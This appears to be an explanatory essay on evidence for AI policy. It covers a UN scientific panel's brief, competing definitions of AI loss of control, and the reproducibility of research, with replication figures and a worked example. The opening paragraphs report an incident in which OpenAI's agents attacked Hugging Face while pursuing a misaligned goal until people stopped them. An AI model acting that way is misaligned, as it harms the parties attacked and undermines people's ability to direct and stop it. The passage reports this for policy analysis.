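The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in its first report on 1 July that governments need scientific evidence but may get it too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). OpenAI's engineers grasped the significance of their agents' attacks that same month.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) introduces a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which the panel released on 21 September without waiting for final editing. The panel took two months, which is fast for a group of 40 experts from every region, given that the IPCC publishes its main reports about every five years. But in August, before the panel had said anything about the incident, OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen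 its law.

A late report can still help governments decide what an event means. The panel concluded that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Singapore document, which came out in July, defines it as AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI's agents arguably meet the panel's definition, but they don't meet Singapore's because people stopped them. Bengio helped lead both groups, so even close colleagues had not agreed on the definition of a term that legislators might want to put in a law.

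### Findings that nobody has repeated

Faster research has its own risk. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues that AI researchers publish so much, with such weak standards, that policymakers struggle to tell sound results from chance ones. The number of papers in computing and information science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedical and clinical research. When the evidence is confusing, companies can also steer regulation by using information that others lack.

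Their main example of the damage is a 2010 economics paper, *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that countries grew more slowly once their debt passed certain levels. Politicians used it to defend spending cuts after the financial crisis. Economists who tried to repeat the analysis later found missing data and calculation errors. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also mention an argument that eurozone governments used the paper to support a treaty limiting debt to 60% of national income. That limit predates the paper, since it comes from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, but the paper may have made it easier to defend.

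Large attempts to repeat published work suggest that the problem is common:

| Field | What researchers tried to repeat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 62 studies from one journal | 14 could be replicated |
| Cancer biology | 193 experiments from 53 papers | 50 could be repeated, with effects 85% smaller on average |
| Psychology | 100 studies | 36% gave a significant result again, with effects about half as large |

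None of these figures is about AI, and the paper doesn't estimate how many findings on AI risk would fail to hold up. The examples also don't show that research written for policymakers is especially unreliable, because the cancer and psychology studies came from prominent journals and were mostly written for other scientists. The danger is greatest when an official acts on a single result before anyone has checked it, whoever it was written for.

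A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a second study can help. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are correct. Their studies support 80% of the correct ideas but also 10% of the wrong ones. They will report 24 positive findings, of which 16 (67%) are right. If an independent team repeats all 24 studies with the same accuracy, about 94% of the findings it also supports will be right.

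Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend that AI researchers register their predictions before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results, as Google DeepMind did after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Larger samples are often easier to obtain in AI than in medicine, because researchers can run a model thousands of times and don't have to recruit patients. Registration can lengthen projects, which is a problem if a minister wants advice in 48 hours. Publishing the data and code with the first result takes much less time, and would have let other economists look for the errors in the debt paper before governments relied on it.
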